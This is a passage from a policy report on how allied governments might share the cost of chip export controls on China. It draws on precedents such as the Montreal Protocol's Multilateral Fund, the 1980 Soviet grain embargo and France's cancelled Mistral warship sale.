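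Allied governments have their own large support programmes. In March 2024 Dutch authorities promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport, training and the power grid around Eindhoven, near ASML's headquarters, after the company said it might expand elsewhere. Japan said later that year it would provide more than ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by 2030. South Korea increased its chip support package to 33 trillion won in April 2025, much of it as low-interest loans.

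These programmes help companies without sharing the cost between countries. If a ban costs ASML €1 billion in profit and the Dutch government spends €1 billion to help it, the company is no worse off, but Dutch taxpayers bear the entire loss instead of ASML's shareholders, many of whom live abroad.

### Trade deals in return for controls

A trade agreement can make another country share the cost. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* proposes that Washington offer allies better trading terms if they adopt matching export controls, and takes America's recent trade agreement with Taiwan as a model. Under that agreement, Taiwan gets preferential terms and access to the American market, and in return Article 5.2 obliges it to write the foreign direct product rule into its own export regulations.

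No one has put a figure on this proposal. In a hypothetical case, Japan sells $40 billion of cars a year to the United States, and Washington cuts the tariff on them by five percentage points. The cut is worth about $2 billion a year if sales don't change. If matching American controls costs Japanese toolmakers $1 billion a year in profit, the bargain is worth up to $1 billion a year to Japan. Tokyo Electron would still lose money unless the Japanese government passed on part of the gain, because the tariff saving goes to carmakers and their American customers.

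The Netherlands would find such a deal harder to arrange. The European Union negotiates tariffs for all 27 members, so the Dutch government can't trade its controls on ASML for a Dutch tariff cut. An EU-wide cut would also help German carmakers and Italian food exporters, while most of the loss from lithography sales would still fall on the Netherlands. Lower tariffs on lithography machines would do little for ASML, since American chipmakers have no other source of EUV machines and few alternatives for immersion DUV.

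A looser version of the idea involves no formal agreement. ITIF's *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025) advises Seoul to block transfers of technology with military uses. According to the paper, this would make South Korea a more trusted partner and improve its access to allied markets, which "would gradually offset the potential decline in exports to China". But Korean firms would lose the Chinese sales as soon as the controls took effect, and no ally would have promised to buy anything in return. AI companies already buy large amounts of Korean memory because they need it, regardless of Seoul's export policy.

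The United States also offers allies exemption from its foreign direct product rule as a reward, which costs it almost nothing. South Korea would have to adopt equivalent controls to qualify, so Korean toolmakers such as Jusung Engineering would apply to their own government for licences but would probably lose the same sales.

### Incentives in the STRIDE Act and Pax Silica

The STRIDE Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in late April 2026, is a more cooperative companion to the MATCH Act. It would require the State Department to coordinate controls with allies on tools, materials, design software and skilled staff. Just Security calls it the "carrots" to the MATCH Act's "sticks", but the incentives Just Security describes are mainly trade agreements that Washington could negotiate alongside the bill.

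An earlier version of the bill relied on penalties. Congress Docket's *Multilateral semiconductor technology supply chain coordination* summarises its six aims. The closest to a commercial benefit is networks of trusted suppliers. If a country's safeguards were inadequate, the Secretary of State would have 21 days to ask for a meeting of an export review board. The Secretary would also have to recommend tougher use of the foreign direct product rule and additions to the Entity List. The summary mentions no payments to countries that cooperate.

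Supporters of tighter controls have put more effort into the MATCH Act than the STRIDE Act. A 2026 letter publicised by American Compass, a conservative think tank, asked Congress to add three chip measures to the annual defence act. The three included the MATCH Act but not the STRIDE Act.

Just Security also argues that stricter common controls would bring allies a benefit in kind, because chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would no longer compete with Chinese firms for ASML's DUV machines. Those chipmakers might get machines sooner or at better prices, but ASML would be worse off because it would have fewer customers bidding for its products.

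In March 2026 the State Department announced a $250 million fund for Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group that the Netherlands joined that June. The fund is for mining and processing critical minerals, for infrastructure, and for manufacturing that supports chip supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary in charge, said his department was "working with Congress" to allocate the money, according to the Indian broadcaster Public TV. Kuo, in *Trump administration's 'Pax Silica' fund to strengthen global semiconductor and AI supply*, describes the fund as the first step in a voluntary consortium that could attract up to $1 trillion from allied investors, including Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates.

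The $250 million is a little over 2 percent of ASML's sales to China in 2025, and the fund's stated purposes don't include compensating for lost sales. The fund could do more to limit the damage from Chinese retaliation. For example, if it pays for a gallium refinery outside China, a Chinese ban on gallium exports will do less harm to American and Japanese companies that use the metal.

### Buying what China no longer can

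Joint purchasing would address lost orders more directly. Allied governments or chipmakers would agree to buy machines that a toolmaker could no longer sell to China. If a ban ended ASML's sales of 60 immersion machines a year at $65 million each, replacing half of those sales would take orders worth almost $2 billion a year.

A buyer that needs 30 more machines would be hard to find. A chipmaker that needs them would probably have ordered them anyway, so its promise to buy them adds little to ASML's sales. A government that bought them without a fab to put them in would be paying to store machines it couldn't use.

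Governments and large companies could instead promise to buy older types of chip from plants outside China. According to a forecast in Just Security, China will overtake Taiwan by 2027 as the largest producer of these chips, which go into cars and household appliances. If European and Japanese carmakers committed to buying a fixed quantity from allied fabs for ten years, the fabs could expand with less risk, and they would need DUV machines and etching tools to do so. Toolmakers would replace some of their Chinese orders, and carmakers would depend less on China. The carmakers would probably pay more for their chips, though, and would want governments to cover the difference, so taxpayers and car buyers would be funding the new orders for toolmakers such as ASML.

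### Mutual aid against Chinese retaliation

Mutual aid addresses a separate cost, the damage China does when it retaliates against a country for its controls. CFR's *Strengthening Strategic Technology Cooperation Between South Korea and United States* urges the two governments to discuss "collective resilience" against such retaliation. It notes that Chip 4, a loose grouping of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, is far from a collective defence pact, in which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Drawing on the political scientist Stephen Walt, it also says that a fair division of costs and benefits is one factor that helps alliances last.

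A bill that Senators Todd Young and Chris Coons introduced in 2023 would let the president help a country under economic pressure by cutting American tariffs on its goods, speeding up export licences or guaranteeing loans. If China stopped buying a Japanese product to punish Tokyo for chip controls, for instance, the United States could cut its tariff on that product to make it cheaper for Americans.

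This would help Toyota or a Japanese food exporter more than Tokyo Electron, because a sale that a toolmaker loses to a Japanese licensing rule is not lost to Chinese coercion. Allies would also have to agree on what counts as retaliation. A scheme that paid only for retaliation against chip controls might well not cover China's 2026 deposits on Japanese dichlorosilane, which are officially about pricing.

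Some versions of mutual defence would increase toolmakers' losses. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, has suggested that Europe respond to Chinese restrictions on rare earths by tightening controls on tools for older chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU considers DUV export ban*. ASML earned €2.4 billion in China in the third quarter of 2025, and more than 90 percent of its Chinese orders were for DUV systems. Europe would be giving up ASML's sales to protect its carmakers and magnet buyers, so to spread the cost it would also need to compensate ASML.

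### Paying toolmakers directly

Sojun Park, a researcher at MIT, makes the clearest call for compensation. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026), Park argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies if it wants their cooperation to last.

Park makes a general case, and turning it into payments would require deciding who pays and who receives the money. Washington might pay alone because it asked for the controls, or every country that gains security might contribute. The money could go straight to ASML or to the Dutch government, which could spend it as it liked. Someone would also have to estimate how much profit the controls had cost ASML. No published scheme seems to settle these points for ASML, Tokyo Electron or any other allied toolmaker. The Montreal Protocol's fund for phasing out ozone-damaging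 chemicals offers a precedent for some of these points, but its rules cover the cost of complying with a treaty, not lost export profits.

Washington could fund compensation from its 25 percent share of AI chip sales to China, but the politics would be difficult. ASML is having record years, and American voters might reasonably ask why they should pay it for machines it didn't sell. Applied Materials could ask why a Dutch rival deserved help when Washington had refused Applied a research grant and restricted its Chinese sales more severely than ASML's. Compensation also wouldn't resolve the Dutch government's main complaint, that Congress would be deciding what a Dutch company may export.

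## How did the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund share costs?

Richer countries paid developing countries the extra cost of giving up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. By the end of 2025 the Multilateral Fund had approved about $4.5 billion for this, including grants to Chinese and Indian companies for ending production. It paid nothing to DuPont and the other Western producers for the sales they lost.

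### A trade ban and money for joining

The Montreal Protocol, adopted in September 1987, limits the production and use of chemicals that thin the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and insulating foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Rich countries had to make cuts first, while developing countries had a grace period in which their use could still grow. Members also had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993.

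The trade ban gave small countries that imported their CFCs a strong reason to join, because most of the world's producers were in member countries. China and India were harder to pressure. They made their own CFCs and had large home markets, so they could have carried on outside the treaty.

They also had a fair complaint, because other countries had caused most of the damage and Western companies owned much of the technology for replacing CFCs. Even in the mid-1990s, India used no more than 20 grams of ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year, while the treaty allowed developing countries 300 grams, according to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*. The 1987 text included a promise to help developing countries but no sum. China and India refused to join until they got a firmer offer. If hundreds of millions of their households bought refrigerators that used CFCs, the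 increase could cancel out much of other countries' cuts, which gave China and India bargaining power.

The members agreed to create the Fund at a meeting in London in June 1990. The United States had opposed it, fearing a precedent for climate change, but dropped its objection shortly before the meeting. The amended preamble says that the cost is predictable and that the money can make a substantial difference to a scientifically established problem. This wording made it harder to cite the Fund as a model for problems with open-ended costs.

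The members budgeted $160 million for the first three years and allowed up to $80 million more if other countries joined, which in practice meant China and India. The contributors offered the extra money as a side payment to bring in countries that would otherwise have stayed out. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Published figures for the first budget differ because of this addition. The Multilateral Fund's website gives $160 million, while the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) gives $240 million.

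### Who pays, who receives and who decides

All members that the treaty does not class as developing countries are supposed to contribute. Their shares follow the United Nations' budget scale, which is based mainly on national income. Developing countries pay nothing, so the other countries' shares are larger than at the UN. If a country pays 5 percent of the UN budget and all the Fund's contributors together pay 75 percent of it, that country owes about 6.7 percent of the Fund's budget. No country has to pay more than 22 percent.

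Contributors can pay in cash or promissory notes. They can also provide up to a fifth of their contribution through their own projects in developing countries, under the rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

To receive money, a developing country must have used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person per year, either when it joined the treaty or at some point before 1999. The Fund has supported 144 countries under this rule. South Korea is on the treaty's list of developing countries, but the members have urged it not to ask for money. Russia counts as a contributor, so it could not receive money from the Fund. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, paid to end Russian production of CFCs and halons, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report Of The Nineteenth Meeting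 Of The Open-Ended Working Group*.

The money goes mainly to the countries that use the most chemicals, which are not always the poorest. By the end of 2025, low-consumption countries had received about $350 million, or 9 percent of the funds approved for individual countries. TEAP estimates that funding will be even more concentrated over the next few years. In one calculation, finishing the phase-out of the chemicals called HCFCs in 15 countries would cost $398 million, of which China would receive $334 million.

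An Executive Committee of seven members from contributing countries and seven from developing countries approves the spending, and the chair alternates between the two groups each year. The committee tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority within each group. When all 14 members vote, a grant needs ten votes with at least four from each group, so one supported by all seven developing countries but only three contributors would fail.

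This gives each side a veto. At the World Bank, by contrast, countries that put in more capital have more votes. The veto has encouraged both sides to bargain until they agree. In July 2026 the treaty's members faced a possible vote on appointments to another committee but reached agreement without one. It would have been the first vote under the Protocol, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

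The World Bank and UN agencies help countries prepare and carry out projects, and charge the Fund a fee that averages 9.6 percent. Under the early rules, the agencies could approve projects costing less than $500,000, and the committee decided on larger ones.

### Which costs count

The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty compared with what a country or company would have spent anyway. The word "agreed" matters because companies can't simply send the Fund a bill. In 1992 the members adopted a list of costs that the Fund could cover:

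| Who has the cost | What the Fund can pay for |
|---|---|
| Producers of the chemicals | Converting or replacing plants, closing them early, patents, retraining and extra operating costs |
| Manufacturers that use the chemicals | New equipment, patents, research, retraining and extra operating costs |
| Owners and repairers of equipment | Early replacement or modification, recycling and technical help |

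The simplest case is a chemical producer that converts its plant to make a substitute. It can claim the cost of altering the plant, retraining its workers and adapting the technology to local conditions. It can claim higher operating costs only for a limited transition period. Any savings from the new process reduce the grant, and the company must choose the most cost-effective option.

The Fund can also pay for patents, designs and the extra cost of royalties. A company in India might need a licence from an American or European firm to make a substitute, so some of the money meant for developing countries could go to companies in the contributing countries.

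The cost of closing a plant early is closer to a loss of business. The Fund can pay for "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of a plant that made a banned chemical, but only if no converted or new plant replaces it, so a producer can't claim for both closing a CFC plant and building an equivalent one for substitutes. The committee can also set cut-off dates, which stop companies from building plants to be paid for closing them.

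The Fund gives less protection against lost exports. Officials choosing among projects must consider how to avoid "deindustrialization and loss of export revenues", but lost export revenue is not listed as a separate cost. A company would have to persuade the committee to add it, or recover the lost revenue through a payment for closing a plant.

Most of the money for investment projects comes as grants. If a project will pay for itself within a year or two, the committee can offer a very cheap loan instead.

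### Working out a grant for a foam factory

The Fund has helped many manufacturers that used HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in the 1990s and do less damage to the ozone layer. For example, Bestopuf, an Indian producer of rigid insulating foam, stopped using HCFC-141b, which makes foam expand, with financial and technical help from the Fund (Multilateral Fund, *A firsthand account*, 2025).

For example, a hypothetical factory uses 40,000 kilograms of HCFC-141b a year, and a foreign company owns 15 percent of it. The Fund's guidelines cap grants at $7.83 per kilogram for this kind of foam.

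| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment | $240,000 |
| Trials and retraining | $40,000 |
| Extra chemical costs during the transition | $30,000 |
| Minus the value of extra capacity from the new equipment | −$40,000 |
| **Incremental cost** | **$270,000** |
| Ceiling (40,000 kg × $7.83) | $313,200 |
| Minus the foreign owner's 15 percent share | −$40,500 |
| **Grant to the factory** | **$229,500** |
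| Agency's fee (9.6 percent) | $22,032 |
| **Total cost to the Fund** | **$251,532** |

The incremental cost is below the ceiling, so the ceiling doesn't reduce the grant. The foreign owner must pay its own share. If the new foam costs more to make after the transition period, or if customers dislike it and buy elsewhere, the factory bears the loss.

The Fund can check most of these costs against invoices and quotations. The deduction for better equipment is the hardest to check, because the factory benefits from claiming that it would never have bought a new machine without the treaty.

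### Paying Chinese and Indian producers to stop

Grants to factories that used CFCs did little for CFC producers. Business Standard reported that Indian producers resented this because their government expected them to stop making CFCs but arranged aid only for their customers. In the late 1990s the Fund began to pay producers too, under national agreements to end production by a fixed date.

| Agreement | Maximum payment | End of production |
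|---|---|---|
| China, CFCs (1999) | $150 million | 2010 |
| India, CFCs (1999) | $82 million | 2010 |
| China, HCFCs (2013) | $385 million | 2030 |

India's grant took four years of bargaining and was for four companies: SRF, Navin Fluorine, Gujarat Fluorochemicals and Chemplast. India asked for $250 million, the World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million, and the committee approved $82 million, according to Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000). The grant was less than half of the World Bank's estimate, so the final sum depended on negotiation at least as much as on measurement.

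The agreement set an annual limit on India's CFC production. The treaty already required developing countries to freeze CFC production in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and end it by 2010. Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* describes the grant as compensation for the losses producers would suffer by staying within the annual limits. The grant was therefore the closest the Fund came to paying for lost business. India could use the money more flexibly than ordinary project funding, but its government had to take responsibility for meeting the limits.

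By May 2026 the committee had approved $162 million for China's HCFC agreement, and it planned to provide another $47 million in the last stage. The total would be about $209 million, or 54 percent of the agreement's maximum. In 2024, China's HCFC production for uses that the treaty controls was 61 percent below its baseline.

The agreement also required China to retire idle plants, as ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China’s Production of HCFCs* (2013) reports. The committee had good reason to want them retired, since their owners could have restarted them when other plants closed. But a payment for an idle plant compensates the owner for profits the plant wasn't earning.

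Not every plant covered by the agreement has to close, because the treaty doesn't limit HCFCs that factories turn completely into other chemicals, such as the ingredients of non-stick coatings. A company can therefore stop selling HCFC-22 as a refrigerant but keep making it for the plastics industry, which makes its real loss harder to calculate.

The Fund pays in instalments, and inspectors verify production before the committee releases more money. For the Chinese agreement, the agency's fee covers the cost of these checks. Under the Fund's standard terms for multi-year agreements, the committee can withhold an instalment if a country misses its target and reduce the grant for each kilogram over the limit. A government that takes the money and keeps producing therefore risks losing later payments, but it doesn't necessarily have to return what it has already spent.

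The treaty's members can also restrict a country's trade. They first did so in 2025, when they suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea, whose production in 2024 was still above the target in its plan for returning to compliance. Under the suspension, North Korea cannot legally buy HCFCs from other members or sell to them. For a country that breaks its promises, a trade suspension could matter more than losing a grant.

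### What DuPont gained instead

DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs in the 1980s. The Fund did not compensate DuPont or producers in Europe and Japan, because its money was only for developing countries and did not cover foreign owners' shares of factories there.

These companies could replace much of the lost business by selling substitutes. People still needed refrigerators and air conditioners after the CFC ban, so customers had to switch to other refrigerants, and DuPont was one of the few companies able to make them in large quantities. A toolmaker shut out of China, by contrast, gets no new product to sell there.

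CFCs also brought in only around 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so it could afford the change better than a company that made little else. DuPont had to pay for research and new plants itself, with no guarantee that customers would choose its substitutes. But once governments had agreed to ban CFCs everywhere, rivals were less likely to undercut its expensive substitutes by selling CFCs.

The treaty also let producers in rich countries phase out CFCs gradually. Under the schedule agreed in 1992, they had to stop making CFCs for ordinary use at home by 1996, but could still produce up to 15 percent of their country's 1986 output to meet developing countries' basic needs. As production fell, CFC prices could rise, increasing the profit on each remaining tonne. The United States introduced a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals in 1990 that captured part of this gain.

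Rich countries lost their advantage in some substitutes. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Rich countries made most HFCs at first, but *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) found that China and India accounted for half of world production by 2015. In 2016 the members agreed in the Kigali Amendment to cut HFCs too. This created demand for another group of substitutes, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which factories in rich and developing countries were already making.

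### What the money achieved

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Developing countries have given up all the CFCs, halons and methyl bromide that the treaty required them to. They should also phase out HCFCs by 2030, apart from a small amount for existing equipment and a few special uses. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports 10,584 approved projects by June 2026, 86 percent of them complete.

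The Fund measures its results in ODP tonnes, which weight each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer. A tonne of CFC-11 equals one ODP tonne. Since 1991, developing countries have eliminated 510,094 ODP tonnes of production and consumption with the Fund's help. The $4.5 billion approved works out to about $8,800 per ODP tonne. The actual cost was probably lower, because the $4.5 billion also covers administration, unfinished projects and work on HFCs, which aren't counted in ODP tonnes.

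The Fund also calculates that it has avoided greenhouse gas emissions at a cost of seven cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. That very low figure attributes the whole reduction in developing countries between 1995 and 2021 to the Fund's spending. The trade ban, national laws and the falling price of substitutes also contributed. Some countries would have switched without a grant, if only because their suppliers had stopped making CFCs.

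A 2012 review for the treaty's members by the consultancy ICF nonetheless found that the Fund worked efficiently and effectively. China and India joined the treaty only after the London meeting had offered the money, which is still the best evidence that it mattered.

The clearest failure concerned CFC-11. Its emissions began rising in 2013, although developing countries should have stopped making it by 2010. Scientists traced more than half of the increase to China, where illegal plants were supplying foam factories. China cracked down and emissions fell again. The closure agreement had ended production by the companies China had declared, but inspections of those companies could not reveal unreported plants.

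Atmospheric measurements can expose this kind of cheating, but the monitoring network has gaps. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed new stations but failed to agree on how to operate them. Possible host countries were worried about legal liability, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas formed in making HCFC-22, remain higher than the amounts countries report.

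### Late payments and claims of overpayment

The Fund is not allowed to commit money before receiving it. When a contributor pays late, projects wait, but the Fund doesn't go into debt. Russia and several other former Soviet states paid little or nothing in the early years.

The Fund has also had trouble spending its money. From 1991 to the end of 2025, contributors pledged $5.1 billion, the committee approved $4.5 billion and the Fund paid out $3.9 billion. It carried over $246 million of the money due in 2018–2020 for use after 2023. Late contributions and slow projects can both produce such a balance, so it doesn't prove that the Fund asked for too much.

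Contributors made that complaint directly in July 2026, when Australia and the United States said the 2024–2026 budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed. The United States, Canada, Japan and the European Union wanted TEAP to rely more on past costs and actual use of the chemicals.

Some evidence supports the contributors' view on costs. TEAP estimated that 15 countries would need $506 million to finish phasing out HCFCs based on the ceilings in the Fund's guidelines, but $370 million based on the average cost of past projects. The biggest difference was in China, where past conversions in commercial and industrial refrigeration had cost $6.97 per kilogram, less than half the ceiling of $15.21.

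The dispute over actual use arises because a country can use less HFC than its baseline, the level from which the treaty measures cuts. Each baseline combines the country's past HFC use with 65 percent of its HCFC baseline. Suppose a country has a baseline of 900 units but uses only 650. A 10 percent cut lowers its limit to 810, so it already complies. Under its method, TEAP would still estimate the cost of removing 90 units, while the contributors would count no units to remove.

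But demand for air conditioning is growing quickly in many developing countries. The same country might use 850 units in a few years unless it gets help to switch before then. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon argued that the Fund should provide the amount TEAP estimates they need. Small countries objected instead that they get too little when funding is based on kilograms. A country with few refrigerators still has to train technicians and customs officers, and these costs don't fall in proportion to its chemical use.

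### The 2026 replenishment

The members set the Fund's budget every three years. For 2027–2029, TEAP first estimated that the Fund would need $1.28–1.76 billion, then revised this to $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). At a meeting in Kigali that ended on 7 November 2026, the members agreed on $695 million.

| | 2024–2026 | 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| New contributions | $526 million | $360 million |
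| Carried over from earlier years | $429 million | $335 million |
| Interest | $11 million | None listed |
| **Total** | **$965 million** | **$695 million** |

New contributions fell by almost a third. The 22 percent limit means that no country will have to pay more than $79 million over the three years. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, called the total adequate, but EcoPortal reports that many delegates thought it fell short of what developing countries needed.

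The total is only 57 percent of TEAP's lowest revised estimate. Contributors can reply that a lack of money had not been holding projects back, since the Fund was carrying over $335 million, more than a third of its previous budget. The Fund's work on HFCs is also at an early stage. By October 2026 the committee had approved first-stage plans in 91 countries for $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

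Spending less now may only postpone the cost. In May TEAP compared two schedules for paying for HFC cuts through 2035. The one with lower spending in 2027–2029 reduced the funding needed in those years by about $270 million, but added roughly $175 million in 2030–2032 and $95 million in 2033–2035.

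## How have governments compensated losers from earlier embargoes?

Governments that imposed embargoes have usually compensated only their own farmers and companies. Payments to other countries have been rarer, and donors have based them on need or politics more than on lost trade. In one respect, embargoes resemble chip denial more closely than the Montreal Protocol does, because the loser gives up sales to a customer that still wants to buy.

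### American farmers in 1980

On 4 January 1980 President Jimmy Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union, which had invaded Afghanistan the month before. American exporters held Soviet contracts for about 18 million tonnes of corn, wheat and soybean products. Carter exempted the 8 million tonnes of wheat and corn a year that the United States had promised the Soviet Union under an earlier agreement. His agriculture secretary estimated that farm income would fall by about $3 billion if the government did nothing.

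US officials had less than a day to plan compensation for the Soviet grain embargo, according to GAO's *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting The Impact Of The Soviet Grain* (1981). Exporters told them that without help they would have to dump grain on the market or cancel their purchases from farmers, and that some would go bankrupt. The exporters produced no documents to prove this, but the Commodity Credit Corporation, the government's farm-support agency, still took over 202 of their Soviet contracts, worth about $2.4 billion. It resold them, mostly to the same exporters, for about $2.1 billion. Including $163 million to postpone deliveries, the government's provisional loss was about $475 million.

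The agency deducted the exporters' expected profit from what it paid them. It also paid less to exporters that had not yet bought the grain they had promised the Soviet Union, since they no longer needed to buy it. But it ignored gains on sales to other countries. In the first week of the embargo, the price of corn in Chicago fell from $2.62 to $2.30 a bushel. An exporter that had promised Japan a million bushels at a fixed price, and had not yet bought them, could have made an extra $320,000 because of the embargo. GAO recommended that officials count such gains next time.

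The government also bought 8.3 million tonnes of corn and wheat from farmers and local grain stores for $978 million. It generally paid 10 to 50 cents a bushel more than its own estimate of the market price. A third of the wheat was of types the Soviet Union had not ordered, which angered Kansas farmers who grew the type it had ordered. Some of the money therefore went to farmers whose crop the embargo had not directly affected.

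Officials had first hoped to avoid buying corn by paying farmers to store it. They expected this to take 9 million tonnes off the market, but by the end of March it had removed only 4.3 million. Baumes, Womack and Bredahl (1980) concluded in *A Comparison of the Impact of Alternative Government Policies* that storage was also a weaker way to support prices than finding another foreign buyer.

### Did farmers lose, and did the embargo hold?

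The embargo probably cost farmers much less than the government had feared. Wheat prices were back above their pre-embargo level within about a month, but fell again in the spring. A drought then pushed grain prices up, and total American farm exports reached a record that year. Some of those exports probably went to countries whose usual suppliers were now selling to the Soviet Union.

GAO could not separate the embargo's effect on prices from the effects of the drought, high interest rates and the government's own purchases. Some farm organisations believed prices stayed lower throughout 1980. An economic modelling firm found only a minor effect, partly because of the compensation. Agri-Pulse's *Trump tariff war fallout recalls Soviet grain embargo aftermath* reports that the economist McCalla argued decades later that the embargo "probably helped U.S. farmers" in the medium term, because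 the government raised its price supports and bought grain. The article puts total spending on compensation at about $2.2 billion, which overstates the final cost because the government still owned much of the grain it had bought.

The payments may have bought some political support at home, but they gave other grain exporters no reason to join the embargo. Argentina, Australia, Canada and the European Community met American officials in Washington on 12 January and informally agreed to cooperate, without naming quantities. They shipped 13.4 million tonnes to the Soviet Union in the year to June 1980, instead of the 9.5 million they had planned. Private traders in Argentina supplied more than half of the increase. Other countries replaced another 1.8 million tonnes of the embargoed grain.

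The Soviet Union therefore replaced almost half of the 12 million tonnes of American grain it lost that year. It also replaced all the lost soybeans and imported more meat. For the following year, American officials expected it to import a record 34.5 million tonnes of grain, about as much as its ports could handle. Argentina was likely to supply 10 million tonnes. President Ronald Reagan ended the embargo in April 1981.

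Washington spent heavily to protect its own grain producers while foreign producers sold to the Soviet Union in their place. Paying Argentina to withhold its grain might have made the embargo more effective, but it would have been expensive because Argentina could sell to the Soviet Union at a premium.

### The warships France did not deliver

France's cancelled sale of two warships to Russia is closer to the position of a single large toolmaker. In 2011 the French shipbuilder DCNS, now Naval Group, agreed to sell Russia two Mistral-class helicopter carriers for about €1.2 billion. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States, Britain and several central European and Baltic governments pressed France to stop the sale. In a review for the French Senate, *Avis présenté au nom de la commission des finances*, Senator Dominique de Legge (2015) pointed out that European Union sanctions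 did not legally require France to stop it.

France refused the export licences and settled with Russia in August 2015. It returned the €893 million that Russia had paid in advance and added €56.7 million for crew training and equipment.

DCNS already had insurance against a French export ban. Coface, a private company, ran the scheme for the state, which received the premiums and paid the claims. The policy normally covered 95 percent of DCNS's unrecovered costs, but the government raised this to 100 percent for construction, so DCNS could pay its subcontractors in full.

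The policy excluded lost profit, so DCNS had a reason to classify as much of the price as possible as cost. In September 2015, DCNS and Coface were still disputing about €56 million of overheads. Depending on the outcome, DCNS would lose between €90 million and €146 million in profit.

Egypt agreed to buy the ships that month for €950 million to €960 million, part of which paid for training and support. De Legge estimated the result for the French state as follows:

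| Item | Effect on the state's finances |
|---|---|
| Settlement with Russia | −€949.7m |
| Advance payments returned by DCNS | +€893m |
| Compensation to French companies | −€1,050m |
| State's share of the Egyptian sale | +€850m to €900m |
| **Net result** | **−€207m to −€257m** |

The French government had told the public that the resale would leave no loss. In 2023 the national audit office put the cost at €409 million, which was also well above the Senate's estimate. Tran (2023), in *The French Mistral*, reports the €409 million figure but could not establish how the auditors reached it. Tran puts the lost profit of the shipbuilder, DCNS, at about €100 million. If the two figures don't overlap, the total loss was about €509 million, of which the state bore about four-fifths and DCNS the rest.

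The Senate's accounts show no contribution from the governments that had urged France to cancel the sale. France withheld the ships from Russia anyway, so outside payment was not necessary in this case. Insurance made the decision easier by protecting the builder from a loss of around €1 billion, and the resale kept the state's bill manageable. Without a buyer, France would have had two idle warships that cost €2 million a month to maintain and guard.

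The insurance scheme as a whole could absorb the claim, because its state account held €4.3 billion at the end of 2014 after 20 consecutive years of surplus. But the state normally took some of that surplus for its general budget. It had expected €500 million in 2015 and received nothing, so the cost still fell on taxpayers even though the money came from an insurance account.

### Marshall aid and the threat of losing it

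The United States gave its allies far more at the start of the Cold War, but it did not base the amount on the trade they lost. The Marshall Plan provided about $13 billion to rebuild Western Europe between 1948 and 1952. Meanwhile, Washington was restricting exports to the Soviet bloc and persuading its allies to do the same. It was requiring export licences by late 1948, according to the National Academies. From 1949 the allies coordinated their restrictions through CoCom, the embargo committee that the Wassenaar Arrangement later replaced.

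Seppain (1992) finds a close link between American export controls and Congress's approval of Marshall aid. Washington worried that goods it sent to Western Europe would leak to the Soviet bloc, especially through West Berlin, so it extended its controls beyond American territory. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress made explicit that an ally could lose its aid if it sold prohibited goods to communist countries.

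An ally that received $500 million in aid and could earn $100 million from banned sales had a strong reason to obey the embargo if disobeying meant losing the aid. If its aid fell to $50 million, it would earn more from the sales than it would lose. The threat of losing aid could work even if the aid didn't match what an ally lost from the embargo, so a country with little trade with the East could receive as much as one that gave up a large market.

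American aid to Western Europe fell sharply after 1955, which weakened the threat to withdraw it. Aid therefore helps to explain how Washington brought the allies into a strict embargo, but not why they stayed in CoCom until it ended in 1994. They also shared a fear of the Soviet Union, and CoCom's rule that every decision needed unanimous consent protected their interests.

### The right to ask the United Nations for help

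Under Article 50 of the UN Charter, a state that faces "special economic problems" from enforcing Security Council measures may consult the Council about a solution. The article does not entitle the state to money, and it does not cover the chip controls because the Council did not order them.

The first requests for relief followed the UN Security Council's 1966 sanctions against Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain. Portugal said its colony of Mozambique had a right to compensation, and in 1967 it asked the Council to discuss how to pay it. Malawi also asked for consultations. The Council took no specific action on either request, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1993).

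Zambia, Rhodesia's landlocked northern neighbour, did better. In 1973 the Council sent a mission with six experts to assess what Zambia needed to move its trade to other road, rail, air and sea routes. The mission measured the cost of adjusting, not the income Zambia had lost, an approach similar to the Montreal Protocol's incremental costs. Voluntary contributions covered the capital costs for 1973 in full, but UN members later complained that the aid was insufficient. Mozambique, which imposed sanctions after independence and asked for help in 1976, also received less than it needed.

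A much larger test of the article came after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and the Council banned trade with Iraq. Jordan and 20 other states sought help through the United Nations, but most of the money came through a separate group that Washington organised.

### Paying Egypt, Jordan and Turkey

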